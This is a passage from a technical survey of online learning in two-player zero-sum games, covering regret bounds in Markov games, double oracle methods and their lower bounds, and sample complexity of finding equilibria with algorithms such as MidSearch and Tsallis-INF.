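Suppose an algorithm kept all the regrets small. In the first scenario, the learner's total reward from matching pennies must then be close to 0. Its external regret is also small, so neither row would have earned much more than 0 over those rounds. The two rows' totals in matching pennies always sum to 0, so both must be close to 0. The players cannot tell the scenarios apart until halfway, so in the second scenario, always playing row 1 also earns about 0 in the first half, then $T/2$ in the second. Small external regret therefore requires the learner to earn about $T/2$ in total, while small Nash equilibrium regret requires it to earn about 0, so the algorithm cannot keep both small.

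A self-interested learner would take the $T/2$, so the value of the summed matrix is a sensible target mainly when one decision maker controls both sides. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues give the example of selling advertising space as requests arrive, a linear program whose primal and dual problems become the two players. For such cases they propose that both players use the equilibrium of the sum of all matrices seen so far plus a term that keeps the strategies from changing abruptly. The Nash equilibrium regret then grows like $\sqrt T \log T$ if the players see each whole matrix. If they see only the entry they play, they estimate the matrix by importance weighting, which requires them to share their choices with each other, and the bound grows like $T^{5/6}$, up to logarithmic factors.

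### Games that move between states

In many contests the players' actions affect the next situation as well as the current reward. For example, an attacker who gets past the first server faces a different defence at the second. A Markov game models this with a set of $S$ states. An episode has $H$ steps, and at each step the players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and the two actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Over $K$ episodes, the learner's Nash regret is its total shortfall from the equilibrium value of the whole game.

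Each state has its own matrix game, in which each entry is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. A learner who sees the opponent's actions can estimate these matrices by counting, add bonuses, and solve them backward from the last step. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that Yu Bai and Chi Jin used such estimates earlier in 2020 to find approximate equilibria in self-play. Qiaomin Xie and three co-authors proved the same year that the method also works against an arbitrary opponent, with Nash regret of order $\sqrt K$. Tian and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for this case. When the players have $n$ and $m$ actions, its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{H^5 S n m K}$, up to logarithmic factors.

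In a single matrix game, hiding the opponent's actions does not worsen the growth rate of the learner's regret, because Exp3 achieves $\sqrt T$ regret without seeing them. In a game with states, when these actions are hidden, the learner does not know which of them led to the next state, so it cannot learn the transition probabilities, however long it plays.

Tian and colleagues showed that low external regret is then practically out of reach. In their hard example, the learner earns a reward at the end of an episode only if it has chosen a secret sequence of $H$ binary actions. The opponent scrambles the states at random, so the learner cannot tell during the episode whether its actions so far are correct, and it has to find one sequence among $2^H$ by trial and error. The regret is at least of order $\min(\sqrt{2^H K}, K)$, so with 30 steps it grows linearly for about the first billion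 episodes. Nash regret can stay low in this example because the opponent could also change the secret sequence at random in every episode. The value of the game is therefore close to zero, and the learner loses little by missing the reward.

For Nash regret with hidden actions, Tian and colleagues use V-learning. At each state the learner runs a bandit algorithm similar to Exp3 over its own actions, and feeds it the reward plus an estimate of the next state's value. The estimate is a weighted average of past results, and a parameter $G$ sets how strongly it favours recent ones. If $G$ is small, the estimate lags behind when the opponent changes its policy, which adds at most $KH/G$ to the regret. If $G$ is large, the learner discards so much data that noise adds regret of order $\sqrt{G H^5 S n K}$. As functions of $K$, the two terms balance at $G \approx K^{1/3}$, where both are of order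 $K^{2/3}$.

The number of opponent actions does not appear in this bound. That matters when the learner faces several opponents, because the number of their joint actions grows exponentially with the number of opponents.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) considers the opposite case, in which the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. It gives an algorithm whose regret against the best policy in a chosen class is of order $\sqrt K$ and depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. If the class is the set of all policies that choose a fixed action in each state, the same rate holds for external regret, and hence for Nash regret.

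When the opponent's actions are hidden, the best known regret bound stayed at order $K^{2/3}$ for six years. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, improved on it for opponents who change little. They compare the learner with the value of a restricted game in which the opponent may use, at each state, only strategies it has used. Against a fixed policy, this benchmark is the value of the best reply, so the measure is external regret. Their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{LK}$ if the opponent switches policy $L$ times, and never worse than order $K^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

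In November 2026 the same four researchers removed the gap in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They first explain why V-learning gets stuck at $K^{2/3}$. Suppose a state pays 1 in each of the first 990,000 episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. Its average is still 0.99 at the end, so over the last 10,000 episodes the earlier step receives credit for almost 10,000 in rewards that the learner never earned, and 10,000 is $K^{2/3}$ for a million episodes. Restarting the averages more often shortens the lag, but the learner then has to keep relearning which actions are good. They prove that this problem prevents the version of V-learning in their previous paper, with its parameter held fixed, from beating $K^{2/3}$.

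Their new algorithm replaces the running averages with a long list of candidate tables, each predicting the future losses from every state. For each candidate, the learner keeps a separate strategy at every state, designed for the case where that table is correct. After each episode, it raises the weights of candidates whose predictions fit what happened, much as multiplicative weights does with rows. At each state, it mixes the candidates' strategies, adjusting the weights locally to limit the mismatch between its predictions at one step and the next. The regret against any opponent is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{nK}$, up to logarithmic factors, so hiding the opponent's actions no longer worsens the growth rate in games with states either.

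The learner has to update every table in the list, which can contain up to $(HK+1)^S$ tables, or about $10^{37}$ for 10 states, 5 steps and 1,000 episodes. Nobody yet knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate.

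## 2021 to 2025: games with too many strategies to try

The learners in the previous section estimated the payoff matrix entry by entry, so they had to list its rows and columns. This is impossible in many games. A strategy for a board or card game specifies a move for every situation that might arise, and the number of strategies quickly exceeds what any computer can store.

Exp3's regret bound grows like $\sqrt{n \ln n}$ in the number of rows $n$, so it is useless in games with very many rows. The bound for multiplicative weights grows only about 7-fold when the number of rows goes from 10 to $10^{50}$, but the learner would have to store $10^{50}$ weights and find out after every round what each row would have earned. To do better, the learner needs the game to have some structure, such as an equilibrium that uses only a few rows.

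### The double oracle method

In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary hides cameras in it. The robot's rows are the possible paths, of which there are far too many to list. But if the robot knows how likely each camera position is, it can find its best path with a standard shortest-path algorithm, by treating the squares that the cameras probably cover as more expensive to cross. A procedure that finds a player's best pure reply to a given mixed strategy is called an oracle. The double oracle method uses one for each player:

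1. Start with one row and one column.
2. Find an equilibrium of the sub-game that contains only the rows and columns listed so far.
3. Find each player's best reply to the other's sub-game strategy, searching the whole game.
4. Add these replies to the lists and go back to step 2. If both replies are already listed, stop.

When the method stops, neither player has a better reply anywhere in the game, so the sub-game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the whole game. Even before then, the learner's payoff when the column player plays a best reply is a lower bound on the value of the game, and the learner's payoff from its own best reply is an upper bound.

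Suppose a defender can guard one of 1,000 servers. The defender loses nothing if it guards the server under attack. Otherwise, it loses 6 if that server is server 1, 3 if it is server 2 and 1 if it is any other server. Both players start with server 3.

| Sub-game | Servers the defender may guard | Servers the attacker may attack | Value | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | attack on 1 |
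| 2 | 3 | 1, 3 | −6 | guard on 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | −6/7 | attack on 2 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | −3 | guard on 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | −2 | nothing |

In the third sub-game, for example, the defender guards server 1 with probability 6/7 and server 3 otherwise. The attacker's best reply is to attack server 2, and the defender then loses 3. Against the attacker's sub-game strategy, the defender loses at least 6/7 on average whichever server it guards, so the value of the whole game lies between −3 and −6/7. In the last sub-game, the defender guards server 1 with probability 2/3 and server 2 with probability 1/3. It loses 2 on average if either is attacked, and only 1 if any other server is attacked. The method solves this game, which has a million entries, without ever listing 997 of the servers.

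In McMahan and colleagues' robot problem, the method took 14 to 47 iterations. On a map of 135 by 113 squares with 92 possible camera placements, it took 18 seconds, while a linear program for the same problem took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran low on memory.

Policy-space response oracles, introduced in 2017, replace the exact best reply with one that a reinforcement-learning system finds by trial and error. Researchers have used such methods on StarCraft and on Barrage Stratego, a version of the board game Stratego.

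### Online Double Oracle

The double oracle method computes an equilibrium, but not a strategy for playing against an opponent who deviates from it. In rock-paper-scissors, its solution is to play each move with equal probability, even against an opponent who always plays rock. It also requires solving the sub-game for both players. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method for a single player who knows neither the payoff matrix $A$ nor the opponent's policy but sees the payoff vector $A y_t$ after each round.

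The learner keeps a list of rows, starting with one arbitrary row, and runs multiplicative weights only on the rows in the list. After each round, it averages the payoff vectors seen since the list last changed and finds the row with the highest average among all $n$ rows. If that row is not on the list, the learner adds it and resets all the weights to be equal. The rounds between two changes to the list are called a time window.

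If the list has $k$ rows at the end, the learner's external regret against any opponent is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T k \ln k}{2}}.$$

The proof bounds the regret in each window separately. In window $i$ the list contains $i$ rows, so the regret of multiplicative weights against the listed rows is at most $\sqrt{T_i \ln i / 2}$, where $T_i$ is the length of the window. (This uses a sharper form of the bound derived earlier for multiplicative weights, half as large.) As long as the window continues, the best of all $n$ rows is on the list, so the regret against all rows is the same. Since no fixed row can do better over the whole game than the best row of each window does in its own window, the learner can add up the windows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

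$$\sum_{i=1}^k \sqrt{\frac{T_i \ln i}{2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \sum_{i=1}^k \ln i} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T k \ln k}{2}}.$$

The printed proof omits the last round of each window, when the best row is by definition not on the list. That round adds at most 1 per window, so adding $k$ to the bound corrects the mistake. The learner also has to choose its step size without knowing how long the window will last, which increases the bound by a constant factor.

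If both players use this method, the duality gap of their average play is at most the sum of their two regret bounds divided by $T$. Dinh and colleagues also allow searches that take less computation. The learner can wait to add a row until the best row on its list trails the best row overall by more than the square root of the window's length, and regret still grows at the same rate. If the search finds a row within $\varepsilon$ of the best rather than the best itself, the average regret per round may be up to $\varepsilon$ higher.

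### Does the list stay short?

Dinh and colleagues claim that $k$ depends on the size of the equilibrium's support and not on the number of rows, but their theorem doesn't prove this. They acknowledge that the list can grow to include every row in the worst case, and they leave an upper bound on $k$ to future work. They argue informally that play approaches equilibrium against an opponent who also has low regret, so the list will come to include the learner's equilibrium rows. That argument shows only that the list must be at least as long as the support, while the claim requires that it contain few other rows.

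*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) refutes the claim with a game in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick $n-1$, so the support is a single action. But if the double oracle method starts at 0, it adds 1 as the best reply to 0, then 2 as the best reply to 1, and so on through all the numbers. If the starting numbers are random, the expected number of iterations is still proportional to $n$. The players can write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, so a game with 30 yes-or-no decisions can require hundreds of millions of iterations.

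Online Double Oracle does no better when both players use it and start at 0. In round $t$, both mix equally over the numbers from 0 to $t-1$. The number $t$ beats all of these and earns $1 + 1/t$ on average, while any other number earns at most 1. Both players therefore add $t$ to their lists and reset their weights, and they repeat this each round until they have listed all $n$ numbers. With 1,000 numbers, the regret bound is then about 32 times that of ordinary multiplicative weights.

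Even with a short list, the bound is smaller than the one for multiplicative weights only if $k \ln k < \ln n$, which requires $k \le 4$ for a game with 1,000 rows and $k \le 32$ for one with $10^{50}$. The method's main advantage is that the learner needs to store only $k$ weights.

The learner saves time only if it has an oracle, like the robot's, that finds the best row without listing them all, because scanning $n$ payoffs takes about as long as updating $n$ weights. Such an oracle usually requires knowing the game. The robot can calculate its best path because it knows what each camera can see. A learner who doesn't know the matrix would have to observe all $n$ entries of $Ay_t$ after each round, so the theorem doesn't cover a player with reward-only or reward-and-action feedback.

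### Experiments with Online Double Oracle

Dinh and colleagues tested how long the list gets in random games, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and an opponent using multiplicative weights. As they added rows while keeping the number of columns fixed, the list grew at first and then levelled off. It ended up longer in games with larger equilibrium supports. So the list stays short in typical random games of this shape, although it doesn't in the number-picking game.

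The Online Double Oracle paper compares its method with multiplicative weights, fictitious play and the double oracle method in 15 games with 56 to 1,933 strategies, including versions of Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3-by-3 board. Online Double Oracle had the smallest duality gap in almost all of them. Its lead was especially large in the seven games that have a pure equilibrium. In the others, the equilibrium supports ranged from 3 to 27 strategies.

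The regret bound doesn't explain this success. Even if the list never contains anything beyond the support, the bound is smaller than the one for multiplicative weights in only one of the eight games with mixed equilibria, a game with 888 strategies based on the StarCraft program AlphaStar. In Connect Four, where 23 of the 1,470 strategies are in the support, it is about three times as large as the bound for multiplicative weights. All 15 games are small enough to solve by linear programming, so they don't test the method on larger games, where it would be most needed.

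Two simplified forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc, came closer. The researchers counted how many best replies each method used, computing each one exactly. Online Double Oracle needed fewer than the double oracle and policy-space methods to reach a given gap from equilibrium. It also beat counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard poker algorithm, on Kuhn poker and nearly matched it on Leduc poker. Against an opponent restricted to 20 pure strategies, it learned to win, while a policy-space method kept playing cautiously and its payoff stayed about the same.

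### Keeping the old weights

Online Double Oracle discards what it has learned about the rows already on its list each time the list grows. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) attribute the factor of $\sqrt{k}$ in the regret bound to these restarts, because the learner incurs the starting regret of multiplicative weights again in each window.

They avoid restarts by giving each new row the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. This takes a single calculation, because a row's total reward over $\tau$ rounds is $\tau$ times its reward against the opponent's average strategy. If the two rows on the list have weights 2 and 1 and the new row would have had weight 3, the learner plays the three rows with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a restart would give each row probability 1/3.

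The penalty for adding a row is larger if the row takes over a large share of play on arrival, because the learner should have been playing it earlier. If the total penalty grows at most in proportion to $k$, the duality gap is of order $\sqrt{k/T}$. This condition held in the paper's measurements but has not been proved in general. The improvement is also modest. On Leduc poker, where the lists grow to about 130 strategies, it removes a factor of $\sqrt{\ln 130} \approx 2.2$.

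The new bound is also weaker in that it compares the players only with strategies they have already listed, while the bound for Online Double Oracle covers the whole game. Wang and colleagues note that a final search for best replies measures the remaining gap, but they give no rate at which it shrinks, and $k$ can still reach $n$.

In Kuhn poker, the new method found a sub-game containing an equilibrium after about 20 best-reply searches, compared with about 55 with restarts. The results were worse when the researchers introduced errors into the searches, for example by replacing a tenth of the decisions in each reply with random ones. With these errors, the method did worse than restarting on Leduc poker and a small version of the card game Goofspiel, apparently because it gave too much weight to early, unreliable results. A version that discounts earlier results did best in all three games,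 but the researchers chose the discount after seeing the results.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) likewise notes that the number of iterations is hard to bound in general games. It analyzes a method that tries several candidate mixtures in each iteration, on a game where a small support does help. If the support is one strategy, the method takes at most four iterations in expectation.

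### An adversary who learns while the state changes

*Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (Dinh, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to a learner who moves between states. Unlike in the Markov games described earlier, only the learner's actions affect the next state. The opponent sets the payoff of each action in each state by choosing a mixture of $L$ payoff tables, and the learner sees the whole table after each round.

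One approach uses a stricter measure called policy regret, which compares the learner with a fixed policy and accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to that policy. No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent, because an opponent could give the learner high payoffs forever if its first action matches a secret one, and low payoffs otherwise. The approach therefore assumes that the opponent also has low external regret. Such an opponent would learn to hold any fixed policy to about the value of the game. A learner with low external regret gets at least about that value, so it does nearly as well as any fixed policy would have.

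Their algorithm keeps a short list of actions in each state and runs multiplicative weights on it. Its policy regret is of order $\tau^2\sqrt{Tk \log k} + \sqrt{T \log L}$, where $k$ is the number of time windows and $\tau$ measures how many rounds it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. Each new window adds an action in every state, so $k$ is at most the number of actions per state. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are nearly 10 million policies but at most 5 windows. An older algorithm that runs multiplicative weights on all the actions in each state has $\log 5$ in place of $k \log k$, which is smaller once $k$ reaches 3.

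### Payoffs that resemble one another

A learner can also use similarities between entries of the payoff matrix. Two driving routes that differ by one street probably take about the same time in the same traffic, so a driver who tries one learns something about the other. Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2019) used this idea in GP-MW, an algorithm for reward-and-action feedback, in *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs*.

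The learner starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over payoff functions that specifies how strongly the payoffs of any two action pairs are related, so each observed reward also updates the estimates for similar pairs. After each round, the learner computes an upper confidence bound on the payoff of each of its own actions against the action the opponent played. It then updates multiplicative weights as if these bounds were the observed payoffs. GP-MW therefore uses an optimistic estimate for each action it didn't play, where Exp3 records a zero.

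With high probability, the external regret of GP-MW against any opponent is of order $\sqrt{T \log n} + \gamma_T\sqrt{T}$. Here $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ observations can give about the payoff function, which depends on how strongly the payoffs are related. If the payoffs vary very smoothly, $\gamma_T$ grows only like a power of $\log T$, and the number of rows affects regret about as little as it does when the learner sees full payoff vectors. If the payoffs are unrelated, $\gamma_T$ grows like $nm \log T$, and Exp3 has the better guarantee.

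Sessa and colleagues tested GP-MW on ten random 30-by-30 games with smooth payoffs, for 200 rounds, so the learner could observe less than a quarter of the 900 entries. GP-MW had much lower regret than a version of Exp3, and multiplicative weights with noiseless payoff vectors had the lowest. The test favoured GP-MW, which was given the exact distribution the payoffs came from. GP-MW reduces the number of rounds a learner needs, but it needs a weight for every row, so it doesn't help when there are too many rows to list.

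### The hidden game problem

Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, consider games in which a small set $R$ of rows beats all the others. Their motivating example is a debate between AI systems, where the possible moves are all strings of words but only a tiny fraction are relevant, grammatical arguments. They write the learner's payoff matrix as

$$A = A_0 + \rho A_1, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

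where $A_0$ is 1 in the rows of $R$ and 0 elsewhere, and $A_1$ can be any matrix with entries between 0 and 1. A row in $R$ therefore always earns at least 1, and any other row at most $\rho$, whatever the opponent does. The learner doesn't know which $r$ rows belong to $R$.

In such a game, every best reply is in $R$, because any row in $R$ would beat a reply from outside it. A learner who adds only best replies to its list therefore adds at most $r$ rows. Online Double Oracle has no such upper bound on $k$ in general, and the bound holds here because the assumption about the payoffs is so strong.

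Buzaglo and colleagues aim for low swap regret, which measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing each action with a fixed alternative every time it was played. When all players keep their swap regret low, their play approaches correlated equilibrium. The algorithm adds a best reply for each row on the list, computed against the opponent's play in the rounds when the learner was likely to use that row. They state a swap regret of order $\sqrt{T r^3 \log r}$ if the game has a hidden set, and an external regret of order $\sqrt{T \log n}$ in every game.

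As printed, the algorithm adds rows only during the first $\log T$ rounds, which leaves a gap in the proof. Suppose $R$ has two rows and the learner's list starts with row 1. If row 1 is better in those early rounds and row 2 is better from then on, the simpler version of the algorithm, which controls only swap regret, never adds row 2, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Limiting the list to about $T^{1/3}$ rows, rather than limiting when rows can be added, would close the gap. This would not weaken the result, because the stated bound already exceeds $T$ when $r$ is larger than that.

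Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that a learner with an ordinary oracle, which only returns best replies, cannot guarantee low external regret unless its running time grows with the number of rows. It follows that no one can prove in general that Online Double Oracle's list stays short. Buzaglo and colleagues instead use an oracle that finds the best row after adding a random amount to each row's total, which is Hannan's method from 1957. With this oracle, the time per round depends on $T$ but not on $n$. The learner still needs to know how much every listed row would have earned, and the game must have a set of rows that is better against every action of the opponent.

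## 2023 to 2026: how many plays it takes to find an equilibrium

Learning is easier when the opponent is not trying to make the learner fail. The players may cooperate, or one experimenter may choose both actions, as when a company tests its own attack software against its own defences. The aim is then to find a pair of strategies with a small duality gap in as few rounds as possible, and the rewards earned during learning matter less.

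### The worst case

The simplest plan is to play every pair of actions equally often, average the rewards and solve the estimated game. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, calculated how often is enough. If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1, then

$$\frac{8\log(2nm/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

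observations of each entry bring every average within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $\hat v$ be the value of the estimated game. In the true game, the opponent's estimated strategy concedes at most $\hat v + \varepsilon/2$, and the learner's guarantees at least $\hat v - \varepsilon/2$, so the duality gap is at most $\varepsilon$. In the server game, a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 16,000 rounds, and a gap of 0.01 takes 1.6 million.

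This plan needs about $nm/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If both players run a version of Exp3 and average their strategies over time, they need only about $(n+m)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 actions each, that is about 500 times fewer rounds. According to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a 1999 lower bound by Klein and Young rules out a better rate in the worst case.

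### Why some matrices are easier

Consider a 2-by-2 game with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ and no pure equilibrium. Let the learner play row 1 with probability $p$ and the opponent play column 1 with probability $q$, and let $p^*$ and $q^*$ be the equilibrium probabilities. Multiplying out the expected reward gives

$$x^\top A y = v + D\,(p-p^*)(q-q^*), \qquad D = a-b-c+d .$$

If both players are slightly off equilibrium, the reward differs from the value only by the product of their two small errors, but the duality gap is much more sensitive. In the game with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, both players play $(1/2, 1/2)$ at equilibrium. If both play $(0.45, 0.55)$ instead, the learner earns 0.505, only 0.005 more than the value. But either player could gain about 0.05 by deviating, so the gap is 0.1.

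After $N$ observations of each entry, the estimated probabilities are off by roughly $1/(\sqrt N\,|D|)$. The reward is then off by about $1/(N|D|)$, while the gap shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$. Maiti and colleagues therefore distinguish two goals. Finding a pair of strategies whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the value takes about $1/(\varepsilon|D|)$ observations, whereas finding an approximate equilibrium usually takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$. Players who reach the first goal may still have quite exploitable strategies. They also don't learn the value itself to within $\varepsilon$, because adding a constant to every payoff changes the value without changing the equilibrium.

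The players can reduce the cost of the second goal by choosing which way to err. A defender who guards server 1 slightly too often loses $(p-p^*)/3$ to an attacker who switches to server 2. A defender who guards it slightly too rarely loses $2(p^*-p)/3$ to an attacker who switches to server 1, which is twice as much for the same error. The algorithm of Maiti and colleagues first estimates the matrix and then adjusts two of its entries slightly, so that each player's strategy probably errs on the cheaper side. Write $\Delta_m$ for the cost of the cheaper error per unit of probability, taking the larger of the two players' costs:

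$$\Delta_m = \max\big\{\min(|a-b|,|d-c|),\ \min(|a-c|,|d-b|)\big\}.$$

Finding a pair with gap $\varepsilon$ then takes $\big(\Delta_m/(\varepsilon D)\big)^2$ observations, up to logarithms and constants. The count rises to $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$ if that is larger, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. The players need about that many observations to learn which entries are larger, and hence whether the game has a pure equilibrium. The count never exceeds the worst-case $1/\varepsilon^2$.

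In the server game, $D = 1$ and $\Delta_m = \Delta_{\min} = 1/3$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the worst-case count is 10,000, the count for a gap of $\varepsilon$ is about 1,100, and the count for a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the value is 100. The saving on the gap is a fixed factor of nine, however small $\varepsilon$ is. It is much larger in a game such as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 1 \\ 0 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

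where $\Delta_m$ is only 0.01. A gap of 0.0001 takes on the order of 10,000 observations there, compared with 100 million in the worst case.

Maiti and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. When the goal is a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the value, their proof compares three matrices: the original, one with $s = \sqrt{3\varepsilon|D|}$ added to $a$ and subtracted from $d$, and one with the opposite change. The expected reward of a fixed pair of strategies is linear in $s$, but the value is quadratic. A line can meet a parabola at two points but not at three, which is why the proof needs three matrices. Every pair of strategies misses the value of at least one of them by at least $3\varepsilon/2$. The players must therefore distinguish the matrices, which takes about $1/s^2$ observations.

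When the learner has more than two rows, it must also find out which of them the equilibrium uses. Suppose the defender can also patrol between the servers, which catches 30% of attackers at server 1 and 15% at server 2. Against the equilibrium attacker, patrolling earns 0.2, just below the game's value of 0.222. Ruling it out takes about 2,700 observations of each entry, according to Maiti and colleagues' formula for games with two columns. Their algorithm samples all entries equally until it can rule out every unused row, then treats the rest as a 2-by-2 game. They left a full account of games with more columns to future work.

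### Searching for a pure equilibrium

In large games the players save the most by not sampling most of the matrix. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, showed how to do this when the game has a single pure equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is an entry $(i^*, j^*)$ that is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. The gaps

$$\Delta_i = A_{i^*j^*} - A_{ij^*} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta'_j = A_{i^*j} - A_{i^*j^*}$$

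measure how clearly it wins these comparisons. Zhou and colleagues had proved that every reliable method needs at least about $H_1\log(1/\delta)$ samples, where

$$H_1 = \sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2} + \sum_{j\ne j^*}\frac{1}{(\Delta'_j)^2}.$$

This sum includes only entries in the equilibrium's row and column. In a 1,000-by-1,000 game where all these gaps are 0.1, $H_1$ is about 200,000, while the matrix has a million entries. To match the lower bound, a method has to find the equilibrium without sampling most of the matrix.

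The algorithm, MidSearch, repeatedly discards half of the remaining rows or columns. When at least as many rows as columns remain, it does the following:

1. For each column, it samples some randomly chosen rows and estimates a middling entry, one between the median and the upper quartile.
2. It picks the column where this estimate is lowest.
3. It samples every remaining entry of that column and discards the rows in the lower half.

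When more columns than rows remain, the algorithm reverses the roles. It picks the row with the highest median entry and discards the columns where that row earns the most. Once the game is down to 2-by-2, it samples all four entries.

The equilibrium row survives because it earns at least the value $v$ in every column. In the equilibrium column, all other rows earn less than $v$, so the median entry is clearly below $v$. The algorithm picks a column whose median is about as low or lower, so at least half the rows in that column earn clearly less than $v$. This works whichever column it picks, so the algorithm doesn't have to identify the equilibrium column.

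After each halving, the algorithm doubles the number of samples per entry because the surviving rows may be harder to tell apart, so every stage uses about the same number of samples. MidSearch also needs an estimate of the typical gap. It starts with a guess of 1, tests the resulting candidate against the rest of its row and column, and halves the guess if the candidate fails. Each attempt uses four times as many samples as the one before, so the last attempts account for most of the total, which is $H_1$ up to logarithmic factors.

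The researchers tested a faster, less cautious version of MidSearch on matrices designed to mislead players who learn by trial and error. In these games, the second row and column look good on average, but the equilibrium is in the first row and column. With 32 actions per player and a sample budget about 50 times the theoretical count, uniform sampling found the equilibrium in 99 of 300 runs and a version of Exp3 found it in 282. With 128 actions, Exp3 succeeded in only 150 runs. With 1,024 actions and about five samples per entry, MidSearch was still nearly always right.

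MidSearch also solves the dueling bandits problem, in which a learner compares items in pairs to find one that beats every other item more than half the time. According to Maiti and colleagues, earlier methods reached the optimal number of comparisons only under strong assumptions, such as a consistent ranking of the items.

### Tsallis-INF in self-play

MidSearch needs someone to control both players. Ito and colleagues asked how well two separate players can do if each sees only its own rewards and uses Tsallis-INF, a bandit algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin. Let $\hat G_i$ be the total estimated reward of row $i$ so far. In round $t$, the learner plays the strategy $x$ that maximises

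$$\sum_i x_i \hat G_i + 4\sqrt t\,\sum_i \sqrt{x_i}.$$

The first term favours the row with the best record. The second is largest when all rows are equally likely, so it keeps the learner exploring. Its weight grows like $\sqrt t$, while differences between the rows' totals can grow like $t$, so the learner eventually plays a consistently better row most of the time. The learner estimates rewards by importance weighting, as in Exp3. With rewards between −1 and 1, it adds $1-(1-r)/x_i$ to the total of the row it played and 1 to the total of every other row.

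The maximiser has the form $x_i = 4t/(\lambda - \hat G_i)^2$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one row earns 0.1 less per round than the best one. After 10,000 rounds it trails by about 1,000, and the learner plays it with probability 0.028. After a million rounds, the probability is about 0.0004. A row that trails by $\Delta$ per round gets a probability of about $4/(\Delta^2 t)$. Over $T$ rounds, the learner plays it about $4\log T/\Delta^2$ times, and each play adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so regret grows only logarithmically.

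That calculation assumes a fixed opponent, whereas in self-play the opponent is learning too. For a game with a unique pure equilibrium, Ito and colleagues get around this by bounding the same quantity from two sides. Every time a player leaves the equilibrium, it adds a cost to the sum of the two players' regrets against their equilibrium strategies. That sum is exactly

$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_i \Delta_i x_{t,i} + \sum_j \Delta'_j y_{t,j}\Big)$$

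on average. The general guarantee for Tsallis-INF bounds the sum from above by a constant $C$ times $\sum_t \sqrt{x_{t,i}/t}$, added up over the learner's other rows and, in the same way, the opponent's other columns. Each of these terms satisfies

$$C\sqrt{\frac{x_{t,i}}{t}} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_i x_{t,i}}{2} + \frac{C^2}{2\Delta_i t}.$$

The first term on the right is half the regret, so subtracting it from both sides bounds the regret by a quantity of order $\log T$ times the sum of $1/\Delta_i$ over all other rows and $1/\Delta'_j$ over all other columns.

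The same idea works in part when the equilibrium is mixed. Let $I$ and $J$ be the supports of the two players' equilibrium strategies, choosing an equilibrium with the largest supports if there are several. Let $\Delta_i$ now be the amount by which row $i$ falls short of the value against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and define $\Delta'_j$ similarly. Each player's external regret is then at most of order

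$$\sqrt{(|I|+|J|-2)\,T} \;+\; \Big(\sum_{i\notin I}\frac1{\Delta_i} + \sum_{j\notin J}\frac1{\Delta'_j}\Big)\log T .$$

In the server game both players use both actions, so the bound still grows like $\sqrt T$ and is no better than the one that holds against any opponent. The bound improves in large games with small supports. With 1,000 actions per player and three in each support, for example, the coefficient of $\sqrt T$ falls from about 32 to 2.

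Ito and colleagues proved another bound that is small when the equilibrium is mixed but almost pure. In the game with rows $(0, 3\varepsilon)$ and $(1-\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)$, the learner plays row 2 with probability $3\varepsilon$ at equilibrium. If $\varepsilon = T^{-1/3}$, the regret is of order $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithms. In 512 simulated runs for each $T$, the regret of Tsallis-INF grew at close to this rate, and Exp3's grew roughly like $\sqrt T$.

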